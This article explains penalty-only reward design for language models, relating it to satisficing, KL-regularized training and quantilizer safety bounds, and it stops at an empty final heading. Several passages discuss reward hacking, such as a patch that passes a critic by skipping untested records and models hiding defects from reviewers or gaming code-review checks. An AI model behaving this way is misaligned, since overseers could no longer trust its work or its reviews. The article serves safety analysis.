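# Rewards that only penalize defects: satisficing, safety and the cost in capability

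## What is a defect-avoidance reward, and what is the dispute about it?

A defect-avoidance reward is a training signal for an AI system that subtracts points for each defect a reviewer finds in the system's work and adds none for work that is better than defect-free. An adequate answer and a brilliant one get the same maximum score if the reviewer finds no defects in either. An outcome-maximizing reward, by contrast, keeps rising as the measured result improves. The dispute is over how defect-avoidance rewards affect safety and capability. They might make AI systems both safer and worse at their jobs, because the systems gain nothing by going beyond acceptable work.

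Neither the design nor the debate has a settled name or a founding paper. The design has been called "negative-only feedback", "absence-based criteria" (standards of the form "the answer contains no false claims") and "critique-based reward". The arguments about it are spread across writing on satisficing, cautious forms of optimization and learning from failed attempts, most of it about other systems. The labels also cover rewards that don't fit the definition. A critique-based reward, in particular, can still score one defect-free answer above another.

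### Training by reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so a prompt such as "fix this bug" yields a distribution over answers. In reinforcement learning, a rule that produces behavior in this way is called a policy. *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV et al., 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a second neural network, the reward model, gives each pair of prompt and response a single score, and the developer adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns its scores from people's preferences between responses. A reward can also come from a test suite or a reviewer's list of complaints.

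In the training method that Dineen and colleagues use, the model writes a small group of answers to the same prompt (five, in their experiments), and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the answers are five code patches and a reviewer takes off one point per defect. If the patches have 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3 defects, their rewards are 0, 0, −1, −1 and −3, with an average of −1. Training then makes the two clean patches more probable and the worst one less probable, and gives the middle two no push. Both clean patches get the same push, even if one is far better engineered than the other.

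The base policy is the model as it stood before the training step. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its output distribution away from the base policy. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The penalty is proportional to the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised each output's probability. Training a model to always give an answer that the base policy gave one time in a billion therefore incurs nine times the penalty of doing the same with an answer it gave one time in ten. Because the penalty favors answers that the base policy might plausibly have written, its effect depends heavily on the pass rate (*p*), the share of the base policy's outputs in which the reviewer finds no defect.

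### Why reviewers look for defects

The reviewer in this arrangement is the critic, a person or a model that inspects an output and reports its defects. If the critic lists *k* defects in an output *y* and gives each a severity *w*, the reward is

$$R(y) = -(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k)$$

and it equals zero, its maximum, whenever the list is empty.

Asking only for defects makes sense because a critic can point to a flaw. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, build on the observation that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. One of their examples concerns a story about a quiet, hard-working king. A summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and a critique of the summary is that the setting is actually a video game. Readers can check this by reading to the end of the passage, where the king turns out to be "Minecraft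 Steve". But to claim responsibly that a far better answer existed, a critic has to know that answer, which can mean redoing the task.

Although a critic can point out a flaw, nobody can show that an output has none, so the top score means only that the critic found nothing wrong. An undetected defect, meaning a real flaw that the critic misses, therefore earns the same reward as no defect. Checking an output is also not always easier than producing it. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a question about how to solve climate change, which may lead the evaluator into economic questions that depend on climate predictions. They also warn that on subjective tasks, where reviewers want different things, every answer may be open to criticism. In that case, no output would earn the top score of a defect-avoidance reward.

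### Critic models

People are slow at writing critiques, so AI developers have trained models to do it. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to imitate critiques written by people, and human labelers who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers working alone. One of their measurements came close to a defect-avoidance reward. They had the model write two answers and used critiques to pick between them, counting an answer as poor if a human judged any critique of it both valid and severe. This test cannot rank two answers that both pass. They used it to measure how well the model could criticize and did not train a model on it.

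Two years later the same company trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes comments on code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in model-written programs and rate critiques of them, then used RLHF to train the critic to write critiques that rate well. One program in the paper is supposed to open files only inside a particular folder, which it checks by comparing the first characters of the file's path. CriticGPT wrote that a user could get past the check with a similarly named folder, and suggested a more reliable function. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

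A reward that is highest when a critic has no complaints depends on the critic's accuracy, so the more relevant results from McAleese and colleagues are those on the critic's mistakes. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first human reviewer had rated "flawless", most of it not code. Where the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, the rate was 6%. Human reviewers had evidently given the top rating to a fair number of flawed answers. The critic also reports trivial faults and sometimes bugs that do not exist, and its longer lists of complaints contain more real bugs but also more spurious ones. A missed bug gives a flawed output the maximum reward, and a false alarm keeps a sound output from getting it. McAleese and colleagues say they do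 not know which balance is best for training, and they assume, without testing it, that better critiques lead to better models.

By late 2025, OpenAI was using critics of this kind in its daily work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) presents automated code review as a way to keep checking code when coding systems write more than people can read. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviews 100% of the company's internal pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code) and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. The new risks she lists include developers relying too much on the reviewer and models learning to game its checks. The reviewer she describes monitors finished code rather than providing a reward in training.

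When developers do build critiques into a reward, they often still give better responses higher scores, even among acceptable ones. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, had a model at Meta write a critique of each response and then predict a continuous score from both. They trained it on pairs in which people preferred one response to the other, so the score has to separate two responses even when both are acceptable. Dineen and colleagues combine penalties for defects with graded scores. Their reward uses 167 questions about each response, 42 of them pass-or-fail. On each aspect of the response, a single failed check gives a score of −1, as a defect-avoidance reward might, but a response that passes still gets a letter grade, with an A worth 1 and a C worth 0.1.

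### A patch that passes review

A hypothetical case shows what a fully flat reward leaves out. A company's nightly billing job takes ninety minutes and has to finish within sixty. A model writes a 600-line patch that stores intermediate results for reuse, with rules for when each one expires, and the job now takes fifty minutes. The tests pass, the documentation is in order, there is no security hole, and the critic reports no defects, so the patch receives the maximum reward, which is zero.

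The old code queries the database separately for each customer's record. Replacing that loop with a single query would have taken fifteen lines and cut the job to two minutes, and that patch would also have earned zero. The accepted patch uses forty-eight more minutes of machine time every night and leaves nearly 600 more lines to maintain. This difference is an opportunity cost, the value lost because the model did not produce a better output that was available. The loss is large, but it can't be found in any single line of the accepted patch.

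A critic who thought of the single query could write "needlessly complicated", which would turn the missed opportunity into a defect. The extent of the flat top therefore depends on which alternatives the critic knows about. A reviewer that reads only the changed lines would never see the old loop. This may be part of why, in the talk by Trębacz, reviewers with access to the whole repository do significantly better than reviewers that see only the change. Even a reviewer with full access would still have to think of the alternative.

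### Satisficing and maximizing

The idea of treating all options above a threshold alike is much older than language models. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon argued against the picture of an "economic man" who maximizes, meaning that he ranks every possible outcome and picks the highest. Simon proposed a pay-off with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The chooser first looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory and then for an action that is sure to lead to one of them. In 1956, Simon named this behavior satisficing, which means accepting any option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one.

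Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards anything over $15,000 as satisfactory. He acknowledges that any sensible seller would prefer an offer of $25,000 to one of $16,000, though both are satisfactory. He replies that the seller may never face the two offers together, because bids arrive one at a time and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. He adds that the two-valued scale may be a fair approximation when extra money beyond a certain point matters little. Neither reply applies to the billing patch, because training can compare two patches side by side and the difference between fifty minutes and two is substantial.

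Simon proposed satisficing because he wanted a theory of choice that creatures with limited powers of computation could follow, not because of safety. In two chess positions he tried, looking only for clearly won outcomes cut the lines of play worth examining from about 10²⁴ to fewer than 100. The safety argument uses satisficing as a form of mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal with limited effort so that extreme solutions are not sought. A related form is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top share of a trusted distribution of actions.

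### The two positions

One side holds that the flat top removes the incentive to seek extreme solutions. Suppose the developer of the billing job had rewarded speed without limit. A two-minute run would score higher than a fifty-minute one, a one-minute run would score higher still, and past some point the fastest program would be one that skips records that no test covers. This is reward hacking, scoring well on the reward while failing at what the designer wanted. McAleese and colleagues warn that in ordinary RLHF, strong optimization against systematic flaws in human evaluation could lead to dangerous policies. Under a defect-avoidance reward, a model whose patch already passes gains nothing by cutting the runtime further. On this view, giving up the forty-eight-minute saving is justified, since nobody can say in advance which spectacular results are real improvements and which are exploits.

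The other side holds that the same flatness produces mediocre systems, which developers will abandon. People want more from a coding model than patches that nobody can fault, and on open-ended tasks much of the value comes from improving work that already has no defects. A company that trains on a flat reward accepts an alignment tax, which is the capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Its competitors can avoid this tax by using other rewards. If their models find the fifteen-line patch, customers will notice, and developers who then drop the flat reward will lose whatever safety it provided.

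Both claims could be true at once, so the dispute is about how large each effect is. Some tasks lose no capability. When a model adds two six-digit numbers, an answer without errors is already the best answer, so a reward that rises with quality could not improve it. On the billing job, most of the value is lost. The safety benefit is just as uneven, because a model can earn the same maximum reward by hiding a defect from the critic as by doing sound work.

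## Why does a reward that only penalizes defects behave like satisficing?

Under a KL penalty, a reward that only distinguishes passing outputs from failing ones changes how often a model passes but not the relative frequencies of its passing outputs. If the base policy wrote routine patches 24 times as often as outstanding ones, the ideal trained model does too. A short calculation shows why, and which features of the reward cause this.

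### The best policy under a KL penalty

Write π₀(*y*) for the probability that the base policy produces output *y*, π(*y*) for the trained model's probability, *R*(*y*) for the reward and *b* for the strength of the KL penalty. Training tries to maximize the average reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; b\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Imagine moving a sliver of probability onto one output *y*. The objective then changes at the rate *R*(*y*) − *b* log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) − *b*. At the optimum this rate has to be the same for every output, since otherwise moving probability from an output with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the total. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π(*y*) gives

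$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/b}$$

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an update of beliefs, with the base policy as the prior, the reward as the evidence and *b* setting how much the evidence counts. The optimum is also unique. As Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows, any other policy falls short of it by exactly *b* times its KL divergence from π*.

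If the reward is 0 when the critic passes an output and −*c* when it detects a defect, the probability of every passing output is multiplied by the same factor, 1/*Z*, so the ratio between any two of them is the same as under the base policy. The probability of every failing output is multiplied by a smaller factor, *e*^(−*c*/*b*)/*Z*. As *c*/*b* grows, that factor shrinks to zero and *Z* approaches the pass rate *p*. The limit is the base policy conditioned on passing, which gives each passing output probability π₀(*y*)/*p* and each failing output probability zero.

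A developer could get the same distribution without any training by drawing outputs from the base policy until one passes the critic. Korbak and colleagues list this procedure, known as filtering or rejection sampling, as the simplest way to sample from such a target. Simon's house seller does the same thing when he takes the first bid above $15,000. If bids arrive at random and $25,000 bids are half as common as $16,000 bids, he is half as likely to sell for $25,000 as for $16,000. So in this idealized setting, a defect-avoidance reward and a satisficing rule produce the same choices.

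Splitting the KL divergence into parts explains why the mix stays fixed. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits it into parts for the change in pass rate, the reshuffling of probability among correct outputs and the reshuffling among incorrect ones. The derivation uses the divergence of the base policy from the trained one, but the usual training penalty, which runs in the other direction, splits the same way. A pass/fail reward increases only with the pass rate, so any reshuffling within either group adds to the penalty without increasing the reward.

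How large the penalty per defect must be depends on the base policy. By Dymetman's formula, reaching a pass rate of 90% takes a reward gap of about 4.4*b* if the base policy passes 10% of the time, and 2.2*b* if it passes half the time. If the base policy already passes 90% of the time, no gap is needed. The same penalty applied to different base models can therefore produce policies at very different points between the untouched base policy and the fully conditioned one.

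### One output in a hundred

Suppose that, for some task, 75% of the base policy's outputs have a defect that the critic detects (group A), 24% are sound and routine (group B), and 1% stand out (group C). The critic finds no defect in B or C, so the pass rate is 25%. A developer can only penalize A, by 5*b*, or can also give C a bonus of 5*b*.

| Group | Base policy | Penalty of 5*b* for A | Same penalty, plus a bonus of 5*b* for C |
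|---|---|---|---|
| A, detected defect | 75% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| B, routine | 24% | 94.1% | 13.9% |
| C, stands out | 1% | 3.9% | 85.8% |

The penalty alone nearly eliminates A. B and C both become almost four times as common, and B remains 24 times as common as C. Raising the penalty further would bring B to at most 96% and C to at most 4%. The bonus multiplies the odds of C against B by *e*⁵, or about 148, so C goes from rare to the most common answer. A bonus of 3.2*b* would have been enough to make C as common as B.

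The arithmetic is the same whatever makes C stand out. In the billing example, C could be the fifteen-line patch that runs in two minutes. With the flat reward, the model writes the 600-line patch nearly every time; with a bonus for speed, it writes the better patch in six cases out of seven. But C could also be a patch that is just as fast because it skips untested records, and the critic passes it. A bonus for speed makes this patch the model's standard answer, while the flat reward limits it to about one output in 25. If C is an even mix of the two, the flat reward yields about 2% of each and the bonus about 43% of each.

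Both sides of the dispute are therefore describing the same property of the reward. Those who defend the flat top on safety grounds assume that C contains many exploits, while those who object to the lost capability assume that it contains mostly good work. The KL penalty can't settle which side is right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an analysis of training with automatic pass/fail checks, points out that the penalty depends on the trained policy and the reference policy, not on which answers are correct. It can limit how common exploits become relative to their original frequency, but it applies equally to good answers that were just as rare.

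The flat reward also makes undetected defects more common. If C is flawed, training has made it nearly four times as common as before, because the probability removed from A is spread over the outputs that pass, including flawed ones. This factor cannot exceed 1/*p*, a limit that connects this kind of reward to the safety bound for quantilizers. On a task where the base policy passes only one time in a hundred, the limit allows an undetected defect to become up to a hundred times as common.

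### The minus sign

In the calculation above, the penalties don't produce the satisficing, although the name "negative-only feedback" suggests they do. Adding a constant *k* to every reward multiplies every output's weight by the same *e*^(*k*/*b*), and dividing by *Z* removes that factor. A reward of 0 for failing and 5*b* for passing therefore gives exactly the same percentages as −5*b* for failing and 0 for passing.

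Developers already treat 0 and −1 as interchangeable scores for a wrong answer. *F-GRPO* (2026) defines the standard pass/fail reward as 1 for a correct answer and either 0 or −1 for a wrong one. Changing the 0 to −1 doubles the gap between passing and failing, which has the same effect on the optimum as halving *b*. The reward still doesn't favor one passing answer over another.

A reward can consist entirely of penalties and still be outcome-maximizing. Suppose the billing job's reward is minus its runtime in minutes. The 600-line patch scores −50 and the fifteen-line patch scores −2. No output earns a positive score, but the reward keeps rising as the program gets faster. For a reward to behave like satisficing, every output in which the critic finds no defects must get the same score, whether that score is positive, negative or zero.

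The exception is a task in which the model controls how long it works. For example, an agent might edit a codebase step by step while a critic checks each step. If each step has a one-in-ten chance of a defect, and each defect carries a one-point penalty, working for twenty steps loses two points on average. Stopping at once loses nothing, so this reward favors giving up early. If every step also earns one point, twenty steps earn 18 points on average after penalties, and the agent can earn more by adding unnecessary steps. Both rewards still score all defect-free steps equally.

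The invariance fails when a constant is added at every step and episodes differ in length. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on tool-using agents, proves that the formula for π* also holds for whole sequences of steps, with the total reward in the exponent. A constant added once per episode cancels as before. A constant *k* added at every step multiplies the weight of an episode of *T* steps by *e*^(*kT*/*b*), which favors longer episodes if *k* is positive and shorter ones if it is negative. With *k* equal to *b*, ten extra steps multiply an episode's weight by a further factor of about 22,000. A developer can avoid the problem by scoring only the finished work, or by making the critic count unfinished work as a defect. The critic also needs to count missing work as a defect when it scores single outputs, because an empty patch contains no faulty lines and would otherwise receive no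 penalty.

### Penalties that add up

The calculation so far has assumed the same penalty for every failing output, however bad. A critic that lists defects usually adds up a penalty for each one, so the reward still ranks failing outputs. If each defect lowers the reward by 5*b*, an output with one defect gains a factor of *e*¹⁰ over an output with three, the same 22,000 as above. The reward stops rising only when the number of defects reaches zero.

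On easy tasks the difference is minor, because the model soon produces outputs with no detected defects and the ranking below zero stops mattering. On a hard task the base policy may never produce a clean output. If its attempts at a large program contain between three and twelve defects, every reduction in defects within that range raises the reward, and training maximizes the score as it would with any other graded measure. The same holds on subjective tasks if, as Saunders and colleagues warned, some reviewer can always find something to criticize. In these cases training hasn't reached the part of the reward where satisficing applies.

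Rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria, work in a similar way. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies rubrics whose reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. This reward separates a response that meets half the criteria from one that meets most, but all responses that meet every criterion tie. Zhang and colleagues regard such ties between excellent and merely great responses as a weakness, so they show a language model the two best responses and have it write new criteria that tell them apart. Each round raises the quality at which responses start to tie, so a rubric behaves less like a satisficing rule the more it is refined.

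### Rewards compared within a group

The derivation describes the policy that training would reach if it optimized perfectly. The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), trains toward that policy using the group comparison described earlier, but also divides each output's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers that output's probability. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that adding a constant to the rewards or multiplying them all by a positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. Penalizing defects therefore gives the same advantages as rewarding their absence by the same amount, even before the model's weights are updated.

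For a pass/fail reward, Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the advantages in terms of the current policy's pass rate *p*:

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

When a quarter of the outputs pass, each passing output gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. At a pass rate of 90%, the advantages are about +0.33 and −3. So a reward that never rises above zero still produces positive reinforcement whenever some outputs in a group pass and others fail, unlike negative sample reinforcement, which trains only on the failures. When every output in a group passes, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes only through the KL penalty. At a pass rate of 98%, this happens in about 90% of groups of five.

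When penalties are summed and each attempt is compared with the group average, training can reinforce a failed attempt. Suppose five patches have 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5 defects. The average is 4, so training raises the probability of the patch with two defects even though it fails. *CoRPO* (2025) criticizes GRPO for doing this when rewards have several levels, and argues that it contributes to the model settling too early on a narrow set of answers.

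In theory, GRPO with a pass/fail reward still preserves the ratios between the probabilities of passing outputs. Mroueh's formula for the exact optimum at each round multiplies the base policy's probabilities by one factor for passing outputs and another for failing ones. Vojnovic and Yun find that GRPO's version of the KL penalty leads to a different formula from the exponential one, but it also gives equal factors to outputs with equal rewards.

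In practice the ratios shift in favor of responses that were already common. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They sampled 32 attempts per theorem and, for 800 theorems, compared the probability of each correct proof before and after training. GRPO tended to raise the probability of correct proofs that had been likely from the start and almost never raised that of the least likely ones. Compared with the base model, the trained model succeeded more often with a few attempts per theorem but less often with hundreds. He and colleagues see no cause in the objective itself and suspect the optimizer. *ReCo* (2026) proposes more specifically that a frequent response appears in more of the sampled groups and so receives more of the total push. In the A/B/C example, group C would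 then end up below the 3.9% that the formula predicts.

That makes the real algorithm more conservative than a satisficer in one respect, because it loses rare passing outputs that a satisficer would keep at their old share. It loses rare exploits and rare good ideas alike. The rare outputs that disappeared in the experiment by He and colleagues were all valid proofs, because Lean accepts only valid proofs.

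### Training without the KL penalty

If *b* is zero, the formula for π* no longer applies. Every policy that always passes earns the same maximum reward, and Dymetman notes that a model that repeats a single passing answer scores as well as one that keeps the base policy's full variety. In the example, 96% B and 4% C, 100% B, and 100% C are all optimal. The reward alone does not imply satisficing in the sense of the derivation, because it does not tie the choice among passing outputs to the base policy.

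Training without a KL penalty is common, and some developers drop the penalty because they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. The starting model still has some influence on the result. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on math, science questions and tool use with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, and its scores on unrelated benchmarks barely fell. Supervised training on fixed answers lowered those scores much more at the same level of success on the new task. They also prove that, under certain conditions on the set of available policies, this kind of training converges to the passing policy closest to the starting one. They explain that each update only reweights outputs the model already produces. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own outputs rather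 than to the KL penalty.

However, staying close to the base policy on average only weakly protects rare outputs. In the example, the conditioned policy has a KL divergence of 1.39 from the base policy, the minimum for a policy that always passes. A policy that always gives a B answer has a divergence of 1.43, so a model can lose the best 1% of its answers with little increase in divergence. Always giving a C answer raises the divergence to 4.61, and without a bonus for C, the reward does not offset that increase.

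A weak KL penalty can fail too, even though the derivation gives its cleanest result when the penalty is weak. Dymetman built a toy model whose outputs are strings of three symbols from an alphabet of three, and a string passes if its first and last symbols match. The model chooses the last symbol knowing only the middle one, so it cannot represent the conditioned base policy. With a reward gap of 5*b*, as in the A/B/C example, three of the nine passing strings took 97% of the probability. The other six got almost none, though the conditioned policy would have given them about 49%. With a gap of 10*b*, a single string took 97%. Dymetman presents the extension to real language models as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, but it fits the narrowing that He and colleagues measured.

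Developers who want the conditioned policy can also train for it directly. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) defines the training target as the base policy with incorrect answers filtered out, and replaces the usual objective with a family of measures that penalize a model for missing parts of that target. On Lean theorems, the settings that weighted breadth most heavily proved more theorems within 256 attempts than any other method compared, while those that weighted precision did best on the first attempt.

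## How much of the safety of quantilization does it inherit?

With ideal training, a defect-avoidance reward inherits the quantilizer's main safety guarantee. No undetected defect can become more than 1/*p* times as common as it was under the base policy, where *p* is the pass rate. This limit gives little protection unless the base policy is already fairly safe and *p* is not too low. It also weakens quickly when a developer repeats the filtering over several rounds of training or over the steps of a long task.

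### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her 2016 paper, gives the example of a system tasked with winning money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximizer takes the action with the highest expected score, even if that action does great harm that the score leaves out. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top share *q* of the distribution and draws one action at random from that share. With *q* = 1 it imitates the distribution, and as *q* shrinks toward zero it becomes a maximizer.

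Let *h*(*y*) be the hidden cost of an action *y*, meaning any harm that the score does not measure, and assume it is never negative. Write π₀ for the trusted distribution and π_q for the quantilizer's choices. The guarantee takes two lines to prove:

$$\pi_q(y) \le \frac{\pi_0(y)}{q} \quad \text{for every } y$$

$$\sum_y \pi_q(y)\,h(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,h(y)$$

The first line holds because the quantilizer keeps only actions with a total probability of *q* and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*y*) and summing gives the second line. An agent that picks from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the trusted distribution, and one limited to the top 1% has at most 100 times. The designer doesn't need to know what the score leaves out, because the proof works for every non-negative cost. MIRI adds that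 the quantilizer gets the highest expected score of all strategies that keep to such a limit.

### The pass rate in place of *q*

Suppose the score is whether the critic passes an output. A quantilizer with *q* equal to *p* then keeps exactly the passing outputs, so it is the base policy conditioned on passing, which ideal training approaches as the penalty grows. With a finite penalty, training multiplies each passing output's probability by 1/*Z*, and *Z* is never smaller than *p*, so the 1/*p* bound still holds. No policy that always passes can have a lower bound, because the passing outputs had a total probability of *p* under the base policy and must now add up to one, so at least one must become at least 1/*p* times as likely.

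If a coding task has a pass rate of 25% and one base-policy output in 100,000 would silently delete customer records, at most 4 in 100,000 would do so after training. The rate reaches 4 only if the critic passes every such output. If the critic catches a share *d* of them, the rate is multiplied by (1 − *d*)/*p*, where *p* is the pass rate, so here training makes the deletion rarer only if the critic catches more than three quarters of them. In general, training reduces a harm only if the critic rejects harmful outputs more often than outputs overall.

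In the earlier example with groups A, B and C, penalties alone made the rare group C 3.9 times as likely, and the bonus made it 86 times as likely. A larger bonus could have raised the factor to 100, at which point every output would have come from C. Under an outcome-maximizing reward, the only general limit on how much more likely an exploit can become is how rare it was to begin with. An exploit that the base policy produced once in a million outputs can become a million times as common.

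### Who controls the limit

The designer of a quantilizer chooses *q* before the agent acts, but *p* depends on how often the base policy's work on a given task satisfies the critic. The limit is 1/*p*, so the guarantee is weakest on the hardest tasks, where the base policy rarely succeeds and training has the most to add.

A stricter critic can increase the risk. Suppose a new critic rejects half of the outputs that the old one passed, all for trivial faults, and the record-deleting patches have no such faults. The pass rate falls from 25% to 12.5%, and the limit rises from 4 in 100,000 to 8 in 100,000.

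A developer can regain some control by choosing the size of the penalty. If every failing output gets the same penalty *c*, then *Z* is at least *e*^(−*c*/*b*), so no output can become more than *e*^(*c*/*b*) times as likely, however low the pass rate. A penalty of 2.3*b* limits the factor to 10 on every task, but it leaves more defective work than full conditioning would. On a task with a pass rate of 1%, it raises the pass rate only to about 9%, whereas full conditioning would raise it to 100%. The cap also requires the penalty to be the same for all failures. If penalties add up across defects, outputs with many defects lose almost all their weight, and the limit for passing outputs moves back toward 1/*p*. A simpler precaution is to measure the pass rate first and leave out tasks on which it is too low.

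### A safe starting point

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.25 can be up to four times as likely to cause harm as the trusted distribution it samples from, which may be intolerable if the original risk is not small. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares a trusted distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who picks at random from the good-looking ones will almost certainly be fine. But if a quarter of the heap is rotten and the rotten apples are the ones that look good, the quantilizer picks only rotten apples, which the bound permits.

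The survey then discusses where trusted distributions could come from. Adam Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers prompting a language model to write as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. He points out that the model might instead imitate someone who wrongly believes he is good. In a real training run, the base policy may also have already been trained with an outcome-maximizing reward. If that training made an exploit common, the bound is calculated from the higher rate.

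Sampling can give some evidence of safety, though not much about rare events. A developer who checks 100,000 outputs before training and finds no catastrophe can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 100,000. If 25% of outputs pass the critic, training could raise that rate fourfold, to 12 in 100,000. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) proposes a way to predict, for each prompt and within a fixed sampling budget, a lower bound on how many outputs a model will produce before the first unsafe one. Conditioning on a 25% pass rate would shorten the average wait by at most a factor of four. But any such estimate requires a judge that recognizes unsafe outputs, and since the outputs that matter here are those the critic misses, the audit would need a better judge than the one used in training.

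### Costs without a useful limit

The guarantee concerns the average hidden cost, which can be hard to estimate. If one output in ten million does as much damage as ten billion ordinary bugs, it raises the average by a thousand bugs' worth of damage per output, and a test of 100,000 outputs will almost certainly miss it. A commenter on Jermyn's post objects that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden cost has no upper limit. The proof needs only a finite average under the base policy, but without some upper limit it is hard to know whether the average is finite, let alone small.

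Rare, enormous errors also change what happens as selection gets tighter. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, meaning how likely very large discrepancies are. If the tail is long enough, heavy optimization becomes useless for the goal or even harmful to it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the analysis as examining how good the options in the top share α of the measure really are as α approaches zero. A quantilizer with *q* = α chooses from those same options. Tightening the selection keeps helping if the goal has the heavier tail, but eventually does harm if the error has a much heavier one.

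These results are about the limit, so they don't show whether selecting the top quarter is already too much. They are mainly relevant to outcome-maximizing rewards, which keep pushing toward the extreme cases the theorems describe.

### Closeness on average

Developers usually track how far a model has moved by its KL divergence from the base policy. The quantilizer bound instead limits the largest factor by which any output has become more likely. A policy can stay close to the base policy on average and still far exceed this bound. At a pass rate of 25%, the conditioned policy has a divergence of 1.39, and a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the base policy stays at or below 4 in 100,000. Another policy with the same divergence could cause that catastrophe about 16% of the time, because the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the increase. A small KL divergence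 is therefore no evidence that the bound holds, and the evidence has to come from the shape of the reward and how closely training approaches its ideal optimum.

Training can miss that optimum. In Dymetman's toy model, a single string took 97% of the probability. This exceeded the bound, because the conditioned policy gave that string far less, and that was already the most the bound allows. Without a KL penalty, the one answer a model settles on may hide a defect from the critic. He and colleagues measured a shift toward common answers, which would keep rare hazards below the limit, but no theorem guarantees it.

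Distance from the base policy also affects how reliable the critic is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimization pushes a model toward kinds of output that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are less reliable. If the bound holds, it limits this drift, because at a 25% pass rate, a kind of output that made up 0.1% of the base policy's work can make up at most 0.4% after training.

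### Several rounds, several steps

A developer may train for four rounds, using each trained model as the next round's base policy and a stricter critic each time. If each critic passes a quarter of the current model's outputs, each round can make a catastrophe up to four times as likely, and all four rounds together can make it up to 4⁴ = 256 times as likely. A catastrophe with an initial probability of 1 in 100,000 can therefore reach about 1 in 390.

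Repeating the same critic would not cause this growth, because after one round nearly every output passes and the next round adds almost nothing. The growth comes from raising the standard, as Zhang and colleagues do when they add criteria to their rubrics to separate the best responses. If each failure gets the same fixed penalty, a developer can hold the total factor to *e*^(*c*/*b*) by keeping the KL penalty tied to the original model. Moving the reference model forward every round multiplies that limit as well.

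The same multiplication can happen within a single task. Suppose an agent takes ten actions and a critic filters each one at a pass rate of 25%. A given sequence of ten actions can then become 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely. The limit therefore no longer constrains a sequence that the base policy would have produced once in 100,000 attempts.

That worst case requires a harm that depends on the whole sequence, such as ten edits that each look harmless but together switch off a company's backups. If the danger lies in single actions and doesn't depend on earlier ones, the risk per action and the expected number of harmful actions in the task each rise at most fourfold. The weakness was already known, as MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

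Scoring only the finished work can avoid the multiplication. If a quarter of the base policy's complete attempts pass, the factor is 4 for all ten actions together. But if the finished work passes only when ten independent steps are all correct, and each has a one-in-four chance of being correct, about one attempt in a million passes and the factor is again about a million.

### Carey's analysis and experiments

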